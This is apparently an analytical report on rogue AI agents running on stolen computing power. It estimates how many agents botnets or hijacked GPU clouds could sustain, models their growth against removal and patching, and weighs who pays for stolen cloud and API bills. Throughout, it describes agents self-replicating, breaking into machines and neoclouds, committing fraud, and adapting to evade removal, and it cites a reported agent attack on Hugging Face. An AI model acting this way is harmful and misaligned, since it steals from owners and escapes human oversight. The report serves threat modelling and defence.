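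An ordinary desktop could run the same model on its processor, but it would generate fewer than five tokens a second. It would also take a long time to read a long prompt. A model does about two calculations per parameter for each token it reads, so a prompt as long as the Strix instructions (35,000 tokens) takes nearly a quadrillion calculations. At an assumed trillion a second, the agent would wait 16 minutes before it could begin its answer. The estimate therefore leaves out machines without a suitable card.

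| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked machines | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | Proofpoint's count of Smominru |
| Share with a suitable accelerator | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Assumption |
| Share of time available | 5% | 30% | 80% | Low figure from Smominru's mining, others assumed |
| Agents per machine | 1 | 2 | 4 | Memory of gaming cards |
| **Running agents** | **25** | **3,000** | **160,000** | |

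Reports on mining botnets don't include counts of graphics cards, so the nearest evidence is about processors. Guardicore found that just over 200 of Smominru's 90,000 victims in August 2019, or 0.2%, had more than eight processor cores. That suggests very few were powerful machines, although a computer with few cores can have a good graphics card. For 10% of a botnet's machines to have one, the botnet would have to be made up largely of home gaming computers.

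The low figure for time comes from Smominru's income, which equaled what about 30,000 average computers, or 6% of the machines counted, would produce at full load. The high figure assumes that owners leave their computers on and rarely use the card themselves. Four agents fit on a 24-gigabyte card only because copies of the same agent can share the cache of their common instructions. With the Strix instructions stored once, each agent would have room for about 18,000 tokens of its own.

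The result depends most on the share of machines that have an accelerator. Varying only that share gives a middle estimate of 300 to 30,000 agents. Varying only the available time gives 500 to 8,000, and varying only the number of agents per machine gives 1,500 to 6,000.

A much smaller collection of better machines could therefore support as many agents. Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers in November 2026. If half of them had a suitable card that was free half the time, and each card ran two agents, the servers would support about 3,800 agents on average.

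A botnet could run few agents on a large model. At one byte per parameter, Mistral's 675-billion-parameter model takes up 675 of the roughly 1,130 gigabytes of GPU memory on a server with eight H200s. The remaining 450 gigabytes would hold the caches of about nine agents with 100,000 tokens each if each token took as much space as in Llama 3.1 405B, or 20 agents if it took less than half that. Even if one machine in 100,000 were such a server, a botnet of 500,000 would contain only five. With 20 agents per server and each server available 30% of the time, they would run an average of 30 agents at once.

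### Gains and losses over time

A botnet loses machines every day and has to replace them. A simple equation describes how its size changes:

dn/dt = βn(1 − n/K) − δn

Here n is the number of hijacked machines and K is the size of the vulnerable pool, including machines already hijacked. The spread rate β is the number of new machines each hijacked machine captures per day while nearly all of the pool is still free. The removal rate δ is the share of hijacked machines the botnet loses per day. The factor 1 − n/K is the share of the pool still free, so the spread slows as the botnet grows.

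The size stays constant when gains equal losses. Setting dn/dt to zero and dividing by n gives β(1 − n/K) = δ, so the steady level is

n = K(1 − δ/β)

If β exceeds δ, a botnet below the steady level grows towards it, and one above it shrinks towards it. If β is no greater than δ, a botnet of any size loses machines faster than it gains them and eventually dies out.

The Smominru botnet gives a rough value for the daily loss rate δ. It gained about 4,700 machines a day in August 2019, and Sophos counted 43,900 public IP addresses in it that December. If losses matched gains, it lost about 11% of its machines a day, and a machine stayed infected for about nine days on average. The counts come from different months and include repeat infections, so these are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

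The best evidence for β comes from the AI worm that Guan and colleagues tested. It made 20.4 copies in seven days on a network of 33 machines, which fits a β of about 0.6 if nobody removed any copies. The researchers had planted flaws throughout that network, so 0.5 is still a generous value for the internet.

With K = 625,000, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the steady level is 625,000 × (1 − 0.1/0.5) = 500,000 machines. A botnet that began with 100 machines would at first double in less than two days and would reach half its steady level in about three weeks. Its growth would then level off, until it was capturing and losing about 50,000 machines a day. At its steady level, it would support 3,000 agents on the middle assumptions.

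### How patching, detection and rival thieves change the numbers

Better detection raises δ. The table keeps the other values from the example.

| Share removed per day | Average stay | Steady number of machines | Running agents, middle assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 days | 500,000 | 3,000 |
| 20% | 5 days | 375,000 | 2,250 |
| 40% | 2.5 days | 125,000 | 750 |
| 50% or more | 2 days or less | 0 | 0 |

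Doubling the removal rate from 10% to 20% shrinks the botnet by only a quarter, while raising it from 40% to 50% eliminates it. Defenders could therefore work much harder for a long time with little visible effect. The equation also treats all machines alike, which makes eradication look easier than it is. Vollgar's victims removed most infections within two days, but almost 20% lasted over a week, and machines that stay infected that long can keep a botnet going.

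Owners of machines with accelerators would probably find an intruder sooner, because the model would fill the memory they need. But the botnet's weaker machines would keep attacking the stronger ones, so earlier detection would only partly reduce the number of agents. In the example, the botnet captures each free machine at a rate of βn/K, or 0.4 a day. If owners of machines with accelerators removed the agent after one day on average but didn't fix the flaw, the botnet would still hold 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 1), or 29%, of these machines at any time, compared with 80% of the others. The middle estimate would fall from 3,000 agents to about 1,100.

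Patching shrinks K and also lowers β, because a worm that searches at random finds fewer targets. If owners patched half the pool, β would fall to 0.25 and the steady level would fall to 187,500 machines, well under half its previous value. With fewer than 125,000 vulnerable machines left, the botnet would die out.

The equation assumes that a cleaned machine becomes vulnerable again. Smominru reinfected a quarter of its victims. If the owners of the other three quarters closed the security hole, the pool in the example would at first lose 37,500 machines a day. Within weeks, the agent would have to find new flaws or other careless owners.

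Rival thieves also reduce the number of machines available to the agent. If miners held 200,000 of the vulnerable machines and locked everyone else out, the agent's steady level would drop from 500,000 to 300,000. Miners who also deleted the agent's software would raise δ.

AI may help defenders change these rates. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues that cybersecurity probably favours defence, because AI makes it cheap to fix bugs and could give even a small charity round-the-clock security staff. The mining botnets survived on machines belonging to small organisations like this. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, Joshua Saxe, formerly Meta's technical lead for AI security, also argues that AI has favoured defenders so far.

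The evidence on how AI affects the balance between attack and defence is unsettled. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) looked at the number of newly published software flaws in August and found little sign that AI had changed it, apart from a rise among companies in an Anthropic security project and in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software. By the end of November, *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) was describing what it called the biggest change in the history of cybersecurity and listing a dozen or so recent breaches, outages and new flaws. Counts of published flaws and lists of breaches don't measure β or δ, so we can only guess whether AI raises or lowers them.

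### Thousands or millions of human-equivalents

In 2024 METR published a threat model for rogue agents that replicate and found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching thousands or millions of human-equivalents. METR expected them to grow mainly by buying or renting hardware with money they earned, for example through email fraud.

Human-equivalents measure work, so estimating the number of running agents requires a conversion. An agent can work 168 hours a week, while a person works about 40. Assuming an agent running Mistral's largest model gets as much done per hour as a person, each agent would count as 4.2 people. A thousand human-equivalents would therefore require about 240 agents on 12 servers with eight H200s each. At the $4 an hour per GPU assumed earlier, those servers would cost about $9,200 a day, slightly more than the $8,500 that all the world's mining malware would earn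 at a 4.4% share.

A million human-equivalents would need about 95,000 H200s, which would cost $9.1 million a day, or $3.3 billion a year. If the thieves found enough good hardware, theft on the scale of the mining botnets could support METR's figure of thousands of human-equivalents, but it would fall far short of supporting millions.

Critics reply that an operation becomes easier to find as it grows. Suppose the agents' hardware is spread over many sites, and investigators have a 1% chance of finding each site on a given day. With ten sites, they have about a 10% chance of finding at least one. With a hundred, the chance is 63%. One discovery can lead to many others if the sites share a wallet, a supplier or a way of communicating, but it is less likely to expose other sites if each site holds little information about the others.

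Critics also argue that rogue agents can't compete with lawful users, who have far more hardware and don't have to hide. As chip makers and cloud providers vet their customers more carefully, the rogue share of the world's computing power would shrink. The strongest models are also harder for the agents to run because of their size. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights, for example, don't fit on a server with eight H200s.

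A rogue population doesn't need a large share of the world's hardware to survive. Companies rent eight-GPU servers every day, so banning such rentals would hurt many honest customers. Agents also need no wages or office, so they leave fewer of the traces police use to find criminal businesses.

Even agents that are hard to eradicate may do limited damage, depending on their abilities and number. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and investigators estimated that roughly 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the wider incident, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). At 20 agents per server, 1,200 agents would fill 60 servers with eight H200s each. That many agents can break into a well-known technology company, but these ran on OpenAI's own models, while the botnet's 3,000 agents would have to use a much weaker one.

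Some recent warnings concern far larger operations. The Associated Press' *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reports that researchers find it increasingly plausible that AI could break away and pursue its own agenda. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that rogue agents could take over the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). A few thousand small models running on gaming cards could hardly do that unless they gained access to much better hardware.

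### Small GPU clouds as a target

Much of the better hardware belongs to neoclouds, companies that rent out GPUs but are smaller than Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In October 2024, SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* described a couple of dozen new neoclouds with little capacity and relatively little experience running data centres. A year later, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 GPU cloud providers of all sizes.

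Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and former chief scientist of OpenAI, warned in 2026 that neoclouds have limited security. According to MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*, he expects the next successful rogue agents to target a neocloud, whose GPUs could run more copies of them. He urged neoclouds to improve their security substantially and asked companies with strong security models to help.

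The arithmetic supports his choice of target. A cluster of 1,000 H200s, or 125 servers, would support 2,500 agents at 20 per server. That is nearly as many as the middle estimate for a botnet of 500,000 ordinary machines, and each agent would use a far more capable model. But the cluster's owner could lose $96,000 a day in rent and would have good reason to investigate. A theft lasting two days would give the agents as much total running time as 40 hours on the botnet.

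There is also good evidence that some neoclouds have weak security. Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. Most of the flaws they found were already public, some for more than three years. Several providers failed to keep customers properly separated. On one cluster, the testers could run code on another customer's machines, which they demonstrated with a second account of their own. At another provider, they could see how busy other customers' GPUs were, and many were idle, which would suit an intruder because nobody is waiting to use them.

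These tests don't show how easily an agent could take over a whole neocloud. The providers had given the testers access to the clusters, whereas an agent would first have to get that access itself. The providers have since fixed the flaws or confirmed in writing that they did. Some providers also had a second layer of protection that limited what an intruder could reach. Still, outsiders do break into such companies. The breaches Nanos and colleagues listed in November include ones at Lightning AI and Fireworks, which both run AI workloads for customers.

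To run copies of itself on stolen hardware, an agent built on a closed model would also have to steal the model's weights. The largest AI companies rent clusters from neoclouds, so closed weights and the GPUs to run them may be in the same data centre. Those companies usually rent whole machines and restrict what the neocloud's staff can do on them, partly to protect the weights.

A population that relies on a few large clusters is also less stable than the equation suggests. Chance gains and losses nearly cancel out across thousands of small machines, but an agent that depended on three clusters could lose all of them in a week, even if it usually captured clusters faster than it lost them.

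### Where agents would differ from miners

Mining botnets lasted for years with quite simple software, and one of them, Smominru, recovered from an attempted takedown. A worm carrying a small open-weight model could probably persist in the same way, by infecting new machines as owners removed it from others. It could probably keep a few dozen to a few thousand agents running at a time.

A miner's β, K and δ change in its favour only when its operator updates it, whereas an agent could change them itself. Guan and colleagues' worm used newly published security warnings to break into more machines, in effect enlarging K. An agent that noticed which copies disappeared could change its behaviour to lower δ. Lowering δ would help it most when defenders were close to eliminating the botnet. In the example, cutting the removal rate from 10% to 5% enlarges the botnet by only an eighth, but cutting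 it from 40% to 20% triples it.

Agents can also earn money and rent hardware, as METR expected. A server with eight H200s costs $768 a day, so each of its 20 agents would have to earn $38.40 a day to cover the rent. A fast desktop mining Monero earns about 65 cents a day at Monero's late November 2026 price. If agents could earn more than the rent, for example through fraud, their population could grow without finding vulnerable machines, and patching would not affect it. Their losses would instead depend on how well cloud providers checked their customers.

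The critics' point about competition is strongest for rented servers. The rental price reflects what lawful customers will pay, and many of them have better models and no need to hide. An agent whose work was worth less than the rent would lose money on every server. An agent could still rent a few reliable servers for difficult work and use hijacked machines, which cost it little, for small jobs and for spreading. The rented servers would then keep running even if defenders cleaned up the whole botnet.

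## Who would pay for computing stolen by AI agents

If AI agents ran on stolen computing power, other people would pay for it. On a hijacked cloud account, the cost would first appear on the account holder's bill. At the $4 an hour per GPU assumed earlier, $100,000 would pay for about 130 days on a server with eight H200s. Thieves with stolen access to hosted models have run up bills that large in a single day.

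### One $100,000 bill

The $100,000 is a list price, and the theft may have cost the provider much less. If the server would otherwise have been idle, the provider's extra cost was mainly electricity, about $3,100 at ten kilowatts and ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If the thief displaced paying customers, the provider lost nearly the full price. A provider that resells another company's model may also owe that company for the stolen use. The figures in the table are based on an assumed provider cost of $30,000 and an assumed deductible of $10,000 for insured customers.

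| Outcome | Account holder | Provider | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder pays | Loses $100,000 | Gains $70,000 | |
| Provider waives the bill | Loses nothing | Loses $30,000 | |
| Insurer pays | Loses $10,000 | Gains $70,000 | Insurer loses $90,000 |
| Thief repays the account holder | Loses nothing | Gains $70,000 | Thief loses $100,000 |

Each row adds up to a loss of $30,000, the real cost of the computing. The outcomes differ in who bears that loss and whether the provider earns its usual margin on the stolen computing.

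Suppose a detection system would cost the provider $1 million a year and prevent 50 such thefts. A provider that waives these bills would save $1.5 million, so the system is worth buying. A provider that always collects them would lose $3.5 million in margin and also pay for the system. That provider would need another reason to buy it, such as keeping its customers' trust.

In practice, no provider collects every bill. If it collects a fraction q of them, its average gain per theft is

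q × $100,000 − $30,000

This is positive only if q is above 30%, so a provider loses money on theft from customers who mostly can't pay, even if their contracts require them to.

Waiving every bill would weaken the customer's reason to protect its keys, though a theft would still take up the customer's time and interrupt its service. US law takes roughly this approach to credit cards. It limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, so banks and merchants bear most of the loss and have reason to look for fraud. AI companies can also look for fraud, because they see every request and can refuse the next one, but they can't stop a customer from publishing a key by mistake. As a compromise, the provider could charge the customer only its real cost, which is $30,000 in the example, and so not profit from the theft.

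Some business insurance policies cover fraudulent cloud charges, often with a lower limit than for other losses. An insurer can require customers to set spending limits and use multi-factor authentication before it sells them a policy. Many small developers don't have this coverage.

Thieves rarely repay the full value of the computing they steal. Charles Parks had to forfeit only about 14 cents in cash for every dollar's worth he took. Forfeited money also goes to the government, which doesn't necessarily pass it on to the victims.

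### What cloud customers agree to

AWS's customer agreement, updated in June 2026, makes customers responsible for everything that happens in their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. Customers must pay the fees without deducting anything they believe AWS owes them, and AWS can charge 1.5% interest a month on late payments.

AWS's customer agreement limits the company's liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, but does not limit the fees the customer can owe. A customer who usually spends $180 a month could recover at most about $2,160, even if AWS were at fault. Customers must also cover AWS's losses if third parties make claims over activity in their accounts. If an agent used a hijacked account to attack other companies, the account's owner could have to cover AWS's losses from those companies'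 claims as well as the computing bill.

Google's and Microsoft's standard terms also make customers responsible for protecting their credentials. Providers decide whether to refund more than the contract requires, and some Google and AWS customers say they still owed a few thousand dollars after receiving partial credits.

Google makes a firmer promise about mining. Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* offers customers up to $1 million in credits in any 12 months if Google fails to warn them of an attack. The program launched in 2023, when Google described it as sharing the risk, according to SecurityWeek, and it was still running in June 2026.

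To qualify for Google's credits, a customer must subscribe to one of the two higher tiers of its security service and follow its recommended precautions. The programme covers only mining on Linux virtual machines and excludes Google's service for running containers. The credits have no cash value and expire after a year.

Customers can't get credits for charges incurred after Google warns them. If a miner ran up $10,000 a day for ten days and Google warned the customer after three, the credits would cover at most $30,000 of the $100,000. A warning about leaked credentials is enough, even if Google hasn't detected any mining. Customers must also claim within 30 days of the start of the attack, so someone who discovers a miner through the monthly bill may be too late.

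The programme gives Google a financial reason to detect mining quickly, but it would not cover an agent that ran a language model on the same machines. It also does not cover stolen access to hosted models.

### Spending limits

A budget alert tells the customer that spending has passed a set amount, while a hard limit refuses further requests. Azure has long had a hard limit for free trials and other subscriptions that include credit, but not for ordinary pay-as-you-go accounts. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026) reports that Google introduced monthly limits for projects using its Gemini models on 16 March 2026, long after OpenAI had offered something similar.

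Google can also raise some limits without asking the customer. *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026) describes a customer who thought their account had a $250 limit. Google said it could automatically raise such a limit to $100,000 once an account was more than a month old and had spent $1,000 in total. This helps growing businesses avoid interruptions to their service, but it also lets a thief spend 400 times as much.

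Alerts can arrive too late to help. Rod Danan, who runs the interview-preparation company Prentus, told Johnson that Google charged him another $5,000 within five minutes of the first $3,000 alert. The forum post *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, by the owner of a Brazilian tyre shop's account, says that billing data took ten hours to appear. A limit based on such data would also take effect too late, so a provider would have to count requests as they arrive.

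Stopping requests can also harm the customer. In *API Access Blocked Due to Disputed Unauthorized Usage*, a customer describes losing access to OpenAI's models while OpenAI reviewed charges on a stolen key. The customer's product depended on those models, so the theft and the response to it both did damage. A separate limit for each key would reduce this problem, because the provider could block the stolen key and leave the others working.

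### Disputes over stolen AI keys

The published disputes show how much the outcome depends on the provider's discretion.

| Victim | Charges | Who bore the loss, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers in Mexico, February 2026 | $82,314 | Google had not reduced the bill by early March |
| Prentus, March 2026 | $10,138 | Google, after first refusing a refund |
| METR, March 2026 | $600,000 | Not METR, which wasn't paying for its tokens |
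| Developer of a small app, May 2026 | $213 | The developer, who says Google refused a refund |
| Family tyre shop in Brazil, June 2026 | About $14,000 | Unsettled when the family described it |
| Railway's customers, October 2026 | About $740,000 | AI companies that agree to refunds, then Railway |

The Mexican developers usually spent $180 a month, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). Two days of theft left them with a bill equal to about 38 years of normal spending. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that the bill would bankrupt the company if Google insisted on payment.

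Google told Danan it had found no evidence of fraud, but reimbursed him and another customer after Johnson's article appeared. In *Gemini API Billing Spike ($213)*, the app developer says Google confirmed the use was unauthorised and still wouldn't refund it. These accounts come mostly from people unhappy with the outcome, so we can't tell from them how often Google gives refunds, but they suggest that a victim who attracts publicity may be treated better.

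Who was at fault is also disputed. Google told Johnson that most of these thefts happen because customers leak their keys, for example in public code. But Google had long told customers to put the keys for its Maps service in public web pages. A researcher at Truffle Security says Google began allowing the same keys to run Gemini about three years ago. Danan says Google did not tell customers about the change. A customer who had followed the original instructions could therefore owe money for a service they had never used.

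Attackers broke into Railway, which hosts developers' applications, through a previously unknown flaw. Neither the AI companies nor the customers had exposed the AI keys. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, estimate that the attackers decrypted stored settings from at most 100,000 customer workspaces, and believe the attackers wanted AI keys to sell to transfer stations. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that Railway has promised to cover whatever the AI companies won't refund.

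iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, declined to give refunds. A refund may cost a gateway almost the full price because it has to pay for the models it passes requests to, while a company that runs its own models loses only the cost of the computing.

METR's case shows that people have little reason to watch a bill someone else pays. METR didn't notice the theft for weeks, according to *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026).

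### Victims who never get a bill

If a thief took the same 130 days of computing from a university that owns its server, the university would pay about $3,100 for electricity instead of $100,000 in cloud charges. It would also lose some of the hardware's working life, and its researchers might have to wait months for results. If they rented a replacement in the meantime, the university would also pay the $100,000.

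Nobody can waive these costs, because the university doesn't owe them to a cloud provider. It could file an insurance claim or sue the thief, but it would first have to discover the theft and estimate what the lost time was worth. The owner of a hijacked home computer has even less reason to try. An extra 29 cents a day for electricity comes to about $106 a year, which is less than most lawyers charge for an hour.

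Owners of exposed model servers may never notice the theft, so their losses won't appear in any count of refunds or disputed bills.

### When there is no thief to sue

A rogue agent can't go to prison or repay anyone from a salary. It might hold some cryptocurrency, but a court could seize it only if investigators found the keys to the wallet. The victim would have to seek payment from a person or company connected to the agent, such as its developer, its deployer, or whoever released its weights.

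*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a guide by the US law firm Alston & Bird for companies that use agents, discusses how the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, would apply to hacking by agents. The law requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, so someone who tells an agent to break into a computer is in much the same position as someone who uses any other hacking tool.

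The case is less clear if the person gave the agent a vague goal and the agent broke in without being told to. A court might ask whether the user could have foreseen the break-in, or had deliberately avoided finding out how the agent worked. If neither the developer nor the user could reasonably have expected it, Alston & Bird thinks a criminal case would be difficult to prove. No court has yet decided a criminal case about hacking that an agent did on its own.

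Evidence of earlier incidents would make it harder for a company to argue that a theft was unforeseeable, especially if it had ignored warnings like the one OpenAI had before the Hugging Face attack.

Victims can also sue for damages under the same act, but not over the negligent design of software. A developer whose only mistake was careless training could probably rely on that exception. Ordinary negligence law is not much better for the victim, since American and English courts generally don't award damages for purely financial losses, such as a cloud bill, that one stranger causes another.

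One American civil case suggests that courts will at least apply existing law to agents. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent shopped on Amazon for users who had given it their passwords. A court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims, mainly because the access continued after Amazon forbade it. The court's order is on hold while Perplexity appeals. The case offers limited help against a rogue agent, because Perplexity ran the service openly and Amazon knew whom to sue.

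A recent California law generally prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping civil liability just because the system acted autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that two senators introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people harmed by them sue the developers.

A revised European Union directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was negligent, and courts can order companies to disclose evidence. The directive covers only individuals who suffer injury, damage to private property or loss of private data, so a company could not use it to recover the cost of a hijacked cloud account. It also excludes free, open-source software released outside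 commercial activity. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused a loss, but withdrew it in 2025.

In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act also requires intent, and product liability law covers injury and damage to private property. In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law in England and Wales, discussed whether autonomous AI could leave victims with nobody to sue. It raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, which would let a victim sue the system itself but would be useful only if the system had money or insurance.

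### Should the developer pay?

The developer decides how to train and test a model, and usually has more money than the person who deployed it. If developers had to pay for thefts by their models regardless of fault, they would have a strong reason to prevent them, and could buy insurance against those they failed to prevent. Victims also wouldn't have to prove negligence, which they may be unable to do even where it occurred, because they can't inspect a developer's training process.

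The objection to making the developer pay for every theft is that many other people contribute to them. A deployer may have removed the model's safeguards or given it access to the internet, and the victim may have used a weak password. If the developer always paid, both would have less reason to be careful, and smaller developers might be unable to get insurance. Another rule could make deployers pay for thefts by agents they controlled, and developers pay for thefts caused by a known fault in the model, so that each would be responsible for what it could prevent.

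Liability is hardest to assign when a model's weights are open. The company that released them made an irreversible choice and may be the only party a victim can identify. But it can't control copies that other people have altered, and most users run the models lawfully. It also can't add the cost of thefts to the price of a free download. Companies facing full liability might stop releasing capable models. Supporters of such liability might welcome that, but researchers and businesses that depend on open models would lose a great deal.

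### Proving which model did it

A victim who finds a model's files on a hijacked machine can compare them with published weights and identify an exact copy. If someone has altered the weights, the match is less certain. Even an exact match doesn't show who started the agent, because anyone could have downloaded the model.

If the agent used a closed model through a stolen API key, the developer's records could show which model answered its requests. But the records might identify only the key's owner, who is another victim. The developer might also be the company that the victim whose computing was stolen wants to sue, so a court might have to order it to hand over the records.

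The Hugging Face attack was unusually easy to attribute once OpenAI recognised its own agents. OpenAI had run the models and kept records, and METR's investigators spent six days on its premises, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Investigators would get much less evidence from a hijacked server if its owner had wiped it to remove the intruder.

American courts have sometimes compensated victims who couldn't identify the maker of a harmful product. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed women harmed by a drug called DES to sue several manufacturers, each of which would pay according to its market share. But the manufacturers had all made the same drug, whereas AI models behave differently from one another. A court might consider it unfair to make a developer pay for thefts that its model probably wouldn't have committed.

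A compensation fund could pay victims even if nobody identified the model responsible. In Britain, a fund financed through motorists' insurance premiums compensates people injured by untraced drivers. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance and a fund for damage caused by robots. A fund financed by a levy on AI companies would pay victims sooner than a lawsuit would, but careful companies would share the cost of other companies' mistakes. The fund might also compensate owners who left their servers open for losses they could easily have avoided.

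### Who pays first, and who pays in the end

If rogue agents stole computing the way miners have, the owners of the accounts and machines would pay first. Cloud customers would receive the bills, and some would get refunds. Owners of private hardware would pay for the electricity and lose the capacity, often without knowing why. Developers would pay early only if the evidence clearly pointed to them or if they chose to pay to protect their reputation, as Railway did.

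Providers would raise prices to recover much of what they refunded. Suppose a provider with $1 billion in annual revenue waived a hundred bills of $100,000 each. At the assumed real cost of $30,000 per bill, it would lose $3 million, or 0.3% of its revenue. If it passed on the whole amount, a customer who spent $180 a month would pay 54 cents more each month, which is far easier to bear than an unexpected bill for $82,314.

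Railway could spread its loss even more thinly. Its figures imply that it has about 5.4 million workspaces, so $740,000 comes to about 14 cents per workspace, though many may be inactive.

Insurance premiums would spread the cost in the same way. Universities have no such customers to charge, so their losses would fall on research budgets and partly on taxpayers. If thefts became much more common, providers would probably also lower default quotas and check new customers more carefully. Honest customers would then face delays and refused requests as well as higher prices.
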